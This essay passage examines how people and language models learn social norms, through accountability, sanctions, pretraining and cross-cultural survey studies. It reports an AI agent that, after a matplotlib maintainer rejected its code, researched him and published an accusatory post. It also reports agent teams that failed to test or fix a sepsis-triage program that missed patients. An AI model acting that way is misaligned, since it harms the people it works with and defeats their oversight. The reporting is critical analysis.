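Other philosophers view relying on people's word more favourably. Karen Jones, in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), discusses Peter, who lives in a housing cooperative and often can't see what the women there find sexist in people who apply to join. Jones thinks he would do well to trust them. Paulina Sliwa, in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), argues that a good person often asks for moral advice, especially if her own interests might distort her judgement. Neither case shows that the person relying on others understands why they are right. Kenneth Boyd, in "Testifying Understanding" (2017), challenges Hills by arguing that some understanding is easy enough to pass on by telling. For example, hearing "Don't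 shout, the baby's asleep" probably gives most people all the understanding they need of why they shouldn't shout.

Even if Hills is right, her argument supports practice more than accountability. Books contain explanations as well as verdicts, and a reader can try the reasons on new cases by herself. A supervisor who asks "Would you have moved him if he'd been asleep?" gives the care worker the same sort of practice. If answering to someone adds anything else, it may be that the worker has to find a reason the resident could accept, and can't drop the subject when it becomes uncomfortable.

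The weak thesis is surely right that accountability is the usual teacher, but there is less evidence that it is the best. Research on parents who explain their corrections mostly compared explaining with punishing, and did not isolate the effect of making the child give reasons. The best evidence on giving reasons comes from adults. In "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which participants expected to have to justify their judgements. This expectation made people more careful and self-critical mainly when they learned of it before making up their minds and didn't know the audience's opinion. It also helped if they believed the audience was well informed and cared how they had reached their view. People who knew the audience's opinion tended to move towards it, and people who had already committed themselves to a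 view tended to defend it.

These experiments measured judgements over a short time and did not follow anyone's moral development. They still pose a problem for the weak thesis, because ordinary accountability often doesn't meet the conditions. Supervisors usually ask for reasons after the event, and newcomers soon learn what their supervisors think.

### When the community is wrong

On the ward where staff mock anyone who answers the call bell promptly, the newcomer's colleagues may also hold her to account by asking whether she is trying to make them look bad, rejecting her answer, and expecting her to make amends by slowing down. This exchange has the same form as the one about the armchair, but it teaches her to leave people waiting for help.

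The evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 why such norms can last. Suppose someone loses *c* by following a norm and loses *p* when others punish her for breaking it. She does better to comply whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If people also punish those who fail to punish, the enforcers have a reason to keep punishing. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the norm benefits the group, so punishment can stabilise a cruel or pointless norm as well as a useful one. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) cite this result in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* and accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

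Books can contain criticism that no one nearby would voice. Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland, got hold of a schoolbook called *The Columbian Orator* when he was about twelve. His 1845 *Narrative* describes a dialogue in it in which an enslaved man answers every argument his master gives for slavery, and the master frees him. The people with the power to punish Douglass would certainly not have taught him this. He wrote that reading it gave words to thoughts he had already had but could not express.

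One reply is that the criticism in the book also came from people demanding reasons. In the dialogue, one man makes another answer for what he has done, and its author lived among people arguing about slavery. Critics also often appeal to standards their opponents already accept. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that rejecting a norm or trying to change it can itself be normative. The newcomer on the ward could ask her colleagues how their jokes fit with the handbook.

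Philosophers have often used Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to argue that someone can act well against everything his community has taught him. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wicked. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck still acts for good moral reasons, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being even though he couldn't put it that way. Earlier in the novel, however, Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim, Jim tells him plainly what he thinks of it, and Huck eventually apologises. So Jim did hold Huck to account, although Huck's town gave Jim no standing to do that to anyone.

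The reply therefore seems right about where criticism comes from, but it doesn't show that each reader must be held to account before she can understand the criticism. Douglass apparently understood the dialogue very well. The reply does suggest that the value of accountability depends heavily on who can demand reasons. Staff are likely to learn better norms on a ward where residents can complain and get an answer than on one where only staff can.

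### An AI agent and the matplotlib volunteers

In February 2026 an AI agent, a language model equipped with tools and left to carry out tasks by itself, came into conflict with the programmers who maintain matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing charts. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, asked the project to accept a change meant to make the code faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. As he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. *WTF*, Kaj-Sören Mossdorf's report for the technology site heise, also describes the closed request and the attack.

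The extent of human involvement in the post is less certain. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. In a later post on The Shamblog, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. He noted that the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. But he had no logs from the operator's machine, so the percentages are one well-informed person's estimates.

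The agent's post had the form of a demand for accountability, since it publicly blamed someone and called on others to take sides. Shambaugh gave his reasons in *More Things Have Happened*. He said he had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him. The project reserves such tasks so that newcomers can learn with the volunteers' help, and he thought this effort was "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The volunteers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

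The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online. A human newcomer who had behaved like this would have had to win back the volunteers' trust before they looked at her code again. The agent's human operator could have taken the attack down or answered questions under a real name, but did neither. The operator said that when the agent reported negative feedback, their only response was "you should act more professional".

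### Memory, identity and something to lose

The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down". According to them, it also started every session afresh, and its files were its memory. Anything it learned from the dispute would last only if the agent or its operator wrote it down, and either could delete it later. This limit came from how the agent was set up. Developers can give an agent a longer and more secure memory, and the 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues is about agents that remember past interactions and adapt to them.

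It is harder to say who would be held to account, because many copies of a model can run at the same time, each in its own conversation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers what would happen if a court punished an AI agent for a crime. If the court punished a single conversation, the user could open a new one and commit the crime again, but punishing the whole model would also punish copies that had done nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need to hold both AI agents and the people behind them accountable, and that this requires a way to identify distinct agents with stable, coherent goals.

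Shared machinery might even help with teaching. If one copy of a model behaves badly because of what it learned in training, other copies would probably do the same in the same situation, and retraining could correct all of them at once. But retraining looks much more like Strawson's objective attitude than like blame, because developers can change the system without anyone hearing its reasons or receiving its apology.

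Leibo and colleagues propose setting aside what AI systems really are and treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities. A society can take this bundle apart and assign the pieces as it finds useful, provided that whoever holds them can be reached at a stable address. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, if an AI agent earned enough to pay for its own servers and outlived its owner, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

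This could get victims compensated, but it would not necessarily teach the agent anything. Arresting a ship works partly because its owners want it back. An ownerless agent would itself have to treat losing money as something to avoid, and even then it might learn only to avoid getting caught. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a legal arrangement needs only to be useful. Strawson also refused to rest responsibility on a metaphysical theory. But he thought resentment and gratitude were too deep a part of human life for us to choose them for their usefulness, and a court can't make sailors resent a ship by allowing them to sue it.

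### Putting one agent in charge of safety

People in groups often leave a problem to someone else, and teams of AI agents do too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

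Meeting both goals was impossible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, so the average cost is at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about one point for one of the two least capable models and about five for the other.

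The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. On average across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points, about as much as using a single agent did (24 points), although results were uneven on two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety document.

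Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on this task to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. However, another Claude model coded the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased the coding. On a second task, building a news recommender, the explanation held up consistently for only one model.

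A safety lead is responsible for what happens next, but that is only part of being accountable. Nobody in the experiment asked the lead afterwards why patients had died, and it had no chance to apologise or do better. The underlying model didn't change, so the lead's appointment can't have given it a new moral ability. More likely, the model could already act as a person in charge of safety would, and did so when its instructions gave it that role. To test accountability, researchers could question the lead after a bad run, keep the exchange in its memory, and compare its performance on the next task with that of a lead that had seen only its score.

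## How a language model learns norms from text

While developers train a language model to predict text, nobody asks it for reasons or reprimands it, and it has not yet done anything it could be blamed for. But the text contains many examples of people blaming one another, and a model can't predict such text well without learning a lot about what people get blamed for.

In 2016, AI safety researchers discussed a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, since a phone probably belongs to someone. They expected designers to have trouble writing common sense like this into a robot's goals. Leibo and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a language model has already learned this distinction from text, so an engineer can simply tell a robot built on one to behave as a human cleaner would.

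### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, developers minimise the average of −log *p* over all the pieces of text, or tokens. For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, this average is:

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *θ* stands for all the model's internal numbers, which determine the probabilities *p*. Each term uses the probability the model gave to a token based on the tokens before it. *L*, called the loss, would be 0 if the model had given every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the model gives the tokens lower probabilities.

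Suppose ten stories in the training text contain the words "Maya read her sister's diary. When her sister found out, Maya felt". The next word is "ashamed" in eight of them and "proud" in two. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, its average loss on that word is −log 0.5, or 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "ashamed" 0.8 and "proud" 0.2, the average loss falls to −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50. Raising "ashamed" to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.93, because "proud" then has a probability of only 0.01 but is still the next word in two of the stories. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers chose each word.

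The model learns how often people write that someone felt ashamed after snooping. This frequency is good evidence about a norm, but if writers had celebrated snooping in most of the stories, the model would have learned to predict pride.

Real text almost never repeats an opening ten times, so a model can't predict well just by counting what followed each opening. The same internal numbers determine its predictions about diaries, private letters, text messages and locked drawers, so what it learns from one story carries over to others. Maya is unlikely to feel ashamed if the diary is her own, or if her sister asked her to read it. To predict well across all such stories, a model has to take into account whose diary it was, whether Maya had permission and whether anyone found out. Ownership and permission bear on whether she did something wrong, but being found out mostly doesn't.

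The training loss also doesn't depend on whether the people in the text behave well. Correctly predicting a burglar's next move lowers it just as much as predicting his remorse.

### Other people's sanctions

Stories are only one source of norms. In an advice column, a reader describes what she or a relative did, and the columnist says who was in the wrong and why. The rules at a swimming pool state norms outright. Complaints often convey a norm without stating it. A reviewer who writes that the couple behind her talked through the whole film doesn't need to add that people should be quiet in a cinema. People who apologize usually say what they did and who suffered from it, and sometimes what might put it right.

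Emotions in text are particularly useful clues to norm violations. *AI for identifying social norm violation* (2023) points out that norms can be specific to a culture, but the emotions people feel when a norm is broken, such as guilt, may be much more general. A program can therefore use signs of guilt to find violations in text without a list of the rules.

Much of the text a language model learns from records sanctions that other people gave or received. The girl who painted on the kitchen wall had to be shouted at to learn that she shouldn't. A language model can learn the same norm from accounts of children who were shouted at for doing it, without being blamed itself.

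People also learn norms from sanctions aimed at others. Leibo and colleagues (2026) stress that a sanction informs everyone who sees or hears about it. If you tell a friend that the prime minister's behaviour was disgraceful, the prime minister won't hear you, but your friend learns something about what you expect of prime ministers. During pretraining, a language model is always in the friend's position.

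Written sanctions are often easier to interpret than real ones. When the care worker sits down in the armchair and the conversation stops, she has to work out why. A novelist describing the scene would probably mention that the chair was old Mr Harris's. The novelist has then noticed the sanction and identified its cause for the reader, and those two skills make up most of normative competence. Developers sometimes also write explanations of norms specially for training. Some writers leave readers to guess the cause, so text gives a model some practice at interpreting sanctions, but it can learn many norms without much of that practice.

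A record of sanctions also leaves out most of the occasions when people let something pass. People rarely write to an advice column about a stranger whose bad manners they ignored. A model that learns from text might therefore overestimate how often people enforce norms, and Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that models do. They asked 871 American adults what different observers would do, and what they should do, about 450 breaches of everyday norms, such as taking credit for a coworker's work.

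"Do nothing" made up 22% of people's answers when the observer was a relative or close friend of the offender, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted too much gossip and confrontation, although the commercial models shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

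Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too much outrage compared with everyday tolerance. They also suggest that post-training may reward decisive answers or push models towards condemning things. They couldn't tell which explanation was right because they tested only models that had already gone through post-training. Their participants were also predicting other people's reactions, and people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. The models' answers may therefore be even further from what people really do than from what the participants expected.

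### Rating 555 everyday scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict which behaviour people find appropriate. Its 555 scenarios combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In the United States, 555 people each rated a random selection of scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

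The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages, where 100% would mean that the two fell on a straight line when plotted against each other. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.68 points. Strimling and colleagues calculated the same error for each of the 555 participants by comparing that person's ratings with the group's averages, and every participant had a larger error than GPT-4.5.

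The researchers repeated the test with three newer models in August 2025. People could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates to see whether decimals had given the models an unfair advantage.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants with a larger error | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
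| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates explained the most variance, at 91%, although their errors were larger than GPT-4.5's. This can happen if a model puts the scenarios in nearly the right order but spreads them too widely over the scale. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates explained the least, at 82%, and it often gave the same few numbers, such as 7.85.

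One odd error was GPT-4.5's rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. The newer models were all within 1.2 points of the human rating, so this error seems to have been specific to GPT-4.5. The errors that all four models made are harder to dismiss. They all rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, and kissing there one and a half to three points too high. All except GPT-5 also rated reading in church too low, by up to four points.

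Strimling and colleagues offer some plausible but untested explanations. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the considerate way to speak during a film. Books and films may make kissing in a cinema seem more acceptable than the people in the next row find it. The participants probably took "read in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture.

Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Part of this correlation must come from the human data. If the 40 people who rated a scenario were unusually strict, every model would look too lenient on it. But the average ratings had a typical standard error of only 0.32 points, which would produce correlations of about 0.1 to 0.15. Most of the correlation must therefore come from something the models share, such as similar training text.

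Strimling and colleagues conclude that sophisticated models of social norms can emerge from "statistical learning over linguistic data alone". This goes slightly too far, because developers had also trained all four models on people's ratings of their answers, and Gemini's training data included images, audio and video. One would also have to test the models before post-training to find out how much of their knowledge of norms comes from predicting text. Still, text is the most likely source of most of it, since ratings of chatbot answers probably taught the models little about norms such as those for doing jigsaw puzzles in elevators.

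### Comparing a forecast with an opinion

The claim that GPT-4.5 did better than every participant is less impressive than it sounds, because the model estimated the average rating, whereas each participant gave her own.

Suppose five people rate laughing on a bus at 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 6.4, and the closest rating, 7, is off by 0.6. Someone who guesses that the average will be 6 is off by 0.4, which is closer than any of the five. The person who answered 3 may have known that most people are more relaxed about laughter than she is, but she wasn't asked what most people think.

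We can estimate the size of this effect in the real study. With about 40 ratings per scenario and a standard error of 0.32, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from the average. So a participant who gave her honest opinions would have had an error of around 1.6 even if she knew every average exactly, assuming her opinions varied as much as everyone else's. A model could be off by one point on every scenario and still have a smaller error than most people.

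The average of several people's opinions would be a fairer comparison. The average of six randomly chosen participants would be off by about 0.7 points, roughly the same as GPT-4.5, and the average of four would do about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. This is still a good result for the models, since most of us can't consult five other people before deciding how to behave.

Strimling and colleagues respond to the mismatch by arguing that people who rate how appropriate something is are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be, so each rating is already an estimate of the average. This is probably true of belching at a job interview, but it is less convincing for bringing a dog into a bar, where people know that opinions differ and still have their own. The researchers agree that future studies should ask people and models the same question.

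In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most other people would. The statements were not about norms in particular. Each respondent's score combined how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. More than two-thirds of the models scored below the median person, and the best model scored higher than about 64% of people.

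These results don't contradict those of Strimling and colleagues, because many of the models were old or very small, and half of the score depended on the respondent's own opinion. But they suggest that the models' lead over people might shrink a lot if both did the same task.

The 89% figure is the better reason to think that GPT-4.5 knew a lot about everyday norms in the United States, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with individuals. We can't assume the same for other countries, since Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that newer models show less than half of the real differences between societies.

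### People as pattern completers

Leibo and colleagues (2026) develop a theory in which each person has something like a language model in her brain, pretrained on her culture. If people's sense of what is appropriate does work in much this way, it is less surprising that a system with no social life could learn so much about manners.

According to the theory, a person decides what to do by predicting what someone like her would do in a situation like hers. To make the prediction, she starts with what she observes and adds memories and thoughts one at a time, each suggested by what is already in her mind. In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there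 is a plate on the table instead of the banana, she doesn't have to remember that plates are inedible, because her network already makes eating one extremely unlikely.

Leibo and colleagues think that, like Bob's request, a newly learned explicit norm affects what people do only when they bring it to mind. A care worker who hears on Monday that only residents may change the television channel has to recall the rule on Tuesday. If she follows it for months, repetition builds it into her network, and she leaves the remote control alone without thinking about it. The rule is then an implicit norm, like the distance she keeps in conversation. The paper links recalled rules to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories, and absorbed ones to the neocortex. In a language model, the counterparts are the text of the current conversation and the internal numbers that training changes.

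This would explain why people can argue themselves out of some norms more easily than others. Someone who feels she ought to give money to a distant charity may decide that richer people should give first. She would find it much harder to reason herself into standing ten centimetres from a stranger. The theory also fits an experiment in which a distracting task stopped people from rationalising their moral judgements but didn't change the judgements. It fits a study of the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt with bows, as well. Expert Hadza bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in the bows' design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

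If the theory is right, the two routes to learning norms differ less than they seem to. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture have nearly the same network, and that a language model trained on enough of the culture's text is a good substitute for that network. Strimling and colleagues' results give this assumption some support for everyday norms in America, but the shared errors about mumbling and kissing show that the substitute isn't perfect.

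However, the theory begins with adults who already know their culture and deliberately leaves aside how they learned it, so it can't show that children learn norms as language models do. The paper also cites studies in which language models predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. This is evidence that the brain predicts words, but it doesn't follow that people choose their actions in the same way.

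Leibo and colleagues' main argument is that their theory explains everything that reward-based theories explain, with fewer assumptions. But a mechanism that can complete almost any pattern can also explain almost any behaviour after the fact. The paper conjectures that groups will tend to keep their norms and that newcomers will adopt them. Reward-based theories also predict both, so confirming them would not favour either side.

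### What the theory leaves to sanctions

The reinforcement model of punishment treats a sanction as a number that makes an action more or less valuable. Leibo and colleagues treat it as information that changes which action a person is likely to predict for herself. Let *c* be the situation, *a* and *b* two possible actions, and *s* a sign of disapproval. In the paper's definition, *s* is a sanction against *a* if

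*p*(*a* | *c*) > *p*(*b* | *c*), but *p*(*a* | *c*, *s*) < *p*(*b* | *c*, *s*)

For example, a newcomer to the care home might have a 60% chance of sitting in the armchair and a 40% chance of taking a dining chair. Then she sees the others go quiet when a colleague sits in the armchair, and the chances become 10% and 90%. Nobody has punished her, and the theory doesn't need to assume that she expects to lose anything. But she has to know that silence can express disapproval. The theory holds that people learn this from their culture too, as they learn which hand gestures are rude.

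Sanctions also determine what counts as a norm. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern that people repeat because others have followed it before. A convention becomes a norm only when people in the wider society regularly approve of following it or disapprove of breaking it. So on their theory, a model can learn norms without being sanctioned, but only because people sanctioned one another and some of them wrote about it.

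On this account, a sanction can affect a person in two ways. She may remember it, and if she meets the same reaction often enough, it changes her neural network. A language model in ordinary use is affected only in the first way. A user's rebuke can change how the model behaves for the rest of the conversation, or for longer if the system saves a note of it, but the model's weights stay the same until its developers train it again.

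## Whose norms the text represents

A language model can learn a community's norms from text only if somebody has written about them, and people write far more about some communities than about others. Developers then decide which text to keep and, in post-training, whose ratings and instructions to use. Each of these steps can give some people's norms more weight than others'.

### From the web to the finished model

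About half of the world's websites are in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English at 49.5% for August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much of the text that developers train language models on, acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

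The gap is clearer if we count text instead of websites. FineWeb, a large public training corpus based on Common Crawl, has over 15 trillion tokens in its English version and over three trillion words in its version for other languages, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so FineWeb has three to four times as much English as all other languages combined. Some of the text about a country also comes from its government. The same paper reports extracting 118 million state media articles from the two corpora, and a state newspaper's account of how citizens behave may be inaccurate.

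English text also leans towards the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "-ize" and "-ise" spellings. The American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora they checked, and the average share of American spellings was 73% on Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. We shouldn't expect an even split, since the United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but British forms are also standard in much of the English-speaking world, including India and Nigeria. Spelling is a rough sign of who wrote the text, though it isn't direct evidence about manners.

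Developers also filter out much of the web. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes how to rebuild the quality filter for PaLM, an earlier Google model. A small program learns to tell ordinary web pages from a reference group of Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. It can then score new pages by how closely they resemble the reference group. A forum where villagers complain about their neighbours would probably score badly, even if it revealed a lot about the village's norms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters of this kind tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

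In post-training, the raters matter as well as the writers. American forms made up 76% of the matches in the 21 public post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, and 81% in those covering preferences, rewards and safety. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans. Raters usually follow guidelines, so the people who write the guidelines also have an influence. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a comparison in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality.

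### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

A skewed corpus could still contain enough about every society for a model to learn how their norms differ. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models had learned this, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated everyday scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and kissing, with ten situations. The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society, using much the same method as in the earlier study of American norms.

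A model can misjudge how large cultural differences are or which societies are stricter. Suppose people in three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and 1 on average, and two imaginary models estimate those averages as follows.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Spread compared with survey | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| First model | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.0 |
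| Second model | 0 | −1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

The first model ranks the societies correctly but understates the differences between them. The second gets the size of the differences right but wrongly rates B as stricter than A. Eriksson and colleagues measured spread as the standard deviation across societies. They calculated both measures for each of the 150 scenarios and averaged the results.

| Model | Spread across societies (survey = 100%) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
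|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 |

In all four models' answers, the differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey, and the answers only weakly matched the survey on which societies were stricter. Some of the survey's differences are sampling noise, but correcting for it raised the models' spread only to between 47% and 54% of the survey's, and the correlation with the survey only to between .26 and .40.

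The models did much better at ranking scenarios within one society. This fits their good results for American norms, but the task is also easier. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral in most places, so a model can do well by giving much the same ratings for every society.

Within a society, the models' ratings of different scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the participants' ratings, so the models weren't just avoiding extreme numbers. Eriksson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models lacked information about particular societies or had it but failed to use it when asked. Stronger models released since then may do better, although GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5.

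The survey's participants were volunteers, and about 70% were students. This weakness probably doesn't explain the poor results, because students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, and GPT-5 hardly improved when the researchers asked it about university students.

### Kissing, talking and headphones

The models' performance depended heavily on the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but at only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The other models did well and poorly on nearly the same behaviours.

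Participants had also chosen what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as its main problem. The models tracked differences between societies better for scenarios where participants more often chose vulgarity, rather than inconsiderateness or a lack of sense. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this pattern in GPT-5's answers, then publicly registered it as a prediction before questioning the other three models. The prediction held for all three. The pattern also held after they adjusted for how much societies differed over each scenario.

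Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel writers may warn couples not to kiss in the street, but they are unlikely to mention what the locals think of someone who reads a newspaper in a restaurant. We would expect this kind of error from a learner that depends on text. But the researchers did not count how often people write about each behaviour, and they had only 15 behaviours to compare. Participants called three of these (kissing, flirting and swearing) vulgar far more often than the rest. The association held when the researchers left out any one behaviour, but a larger set could still change the result.

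Training text also mixes writing from different decades. For 26 of the societies, the researchers could compare the new ratings with a survey from the early 2000s, and they asked the models to estimate current norms and those of twenty years earlier. Headphones have become much more common in that time, so the researchers also calculated the results without scenarios about them. Without those scenarios, the changes estimated by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had practically no correlation with the measured changes. The correlation for Gemini was .35.

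### Asking in the local language

All of these questions were in English, and a model might reproduce Turkish norms more accurately when asked in Turkish. Eriksson and colleagues tested this for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The average correlation across societies rose by .04 to .12, and the differences between societies grew but remained smaller than in the survey.

Larger differences between societies aren't necessarily more accurate. Claude's spread across the 16 societies doubled, from 41% of the survey's spread to 82%, but its correlation with the survey rose only from .24 to .29. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

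People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which made the comparison a good test. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. The shared language may make them harder to tell apart, since Arabic text comes from many countries.

### How Western the models are

Earlier research compared models' own answers with people's values and found the answers strongly Western. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, trust and politics. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (*r* = −.70 across 49 countries). GPT also grouped words as Westerners tend to. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, Westerners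 more often choose hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, which are used together.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories. All five models' ordinary answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases. For GPT-4o, this reduced the distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 on the map's scale. But its ordinary answers were already very close to Finland's, and telling it to answer as a Finn increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

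Eriksson and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked four models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the models, these ratings were closest to the ones the model gave for the United States. In Claude, they were closest to the ones for Australia, with the United States second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with people's own responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies.

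The models' errors were also smaller for more developed countries, with correlations between −.52 and −.77. A Western bias could explain this, but so could two properties of the ratings from those countries. People there tended to distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, and their ratings were closer to the worldwide pattern. A model that gives every society similar and widely spread ratings will therefore do better on those countries, even without any special information about them. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, most of the link with development disappeared, and for two models the remaining link was not statistically reliable. However, the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of development from that of the spread of ratings, because the two are closely related.

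Another analysis also counts against a simple bias towards the West. When people in a Western society found something one point more acceptable than the average across all societies, the models' estimates rose by only 0.18 to 0.29 points on average, depending on the model. The figures were 0.18 to 0.33 for African societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. The models' estimates therefore reflected the distinctive views of Western societies no better than those of African ones.

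It is unclear how much of the Western tilt in values comes from the training text. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), the least Western of five models was BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, but the models also differed in other ways. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) doubt that the text alone explains the tilt. Three models from the Chinese company Alibaba still fell in the half of the map that stresses self-expression over economic and physical security, where most Western countries are. But a Chinese developer may also use a lot of English text, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English.

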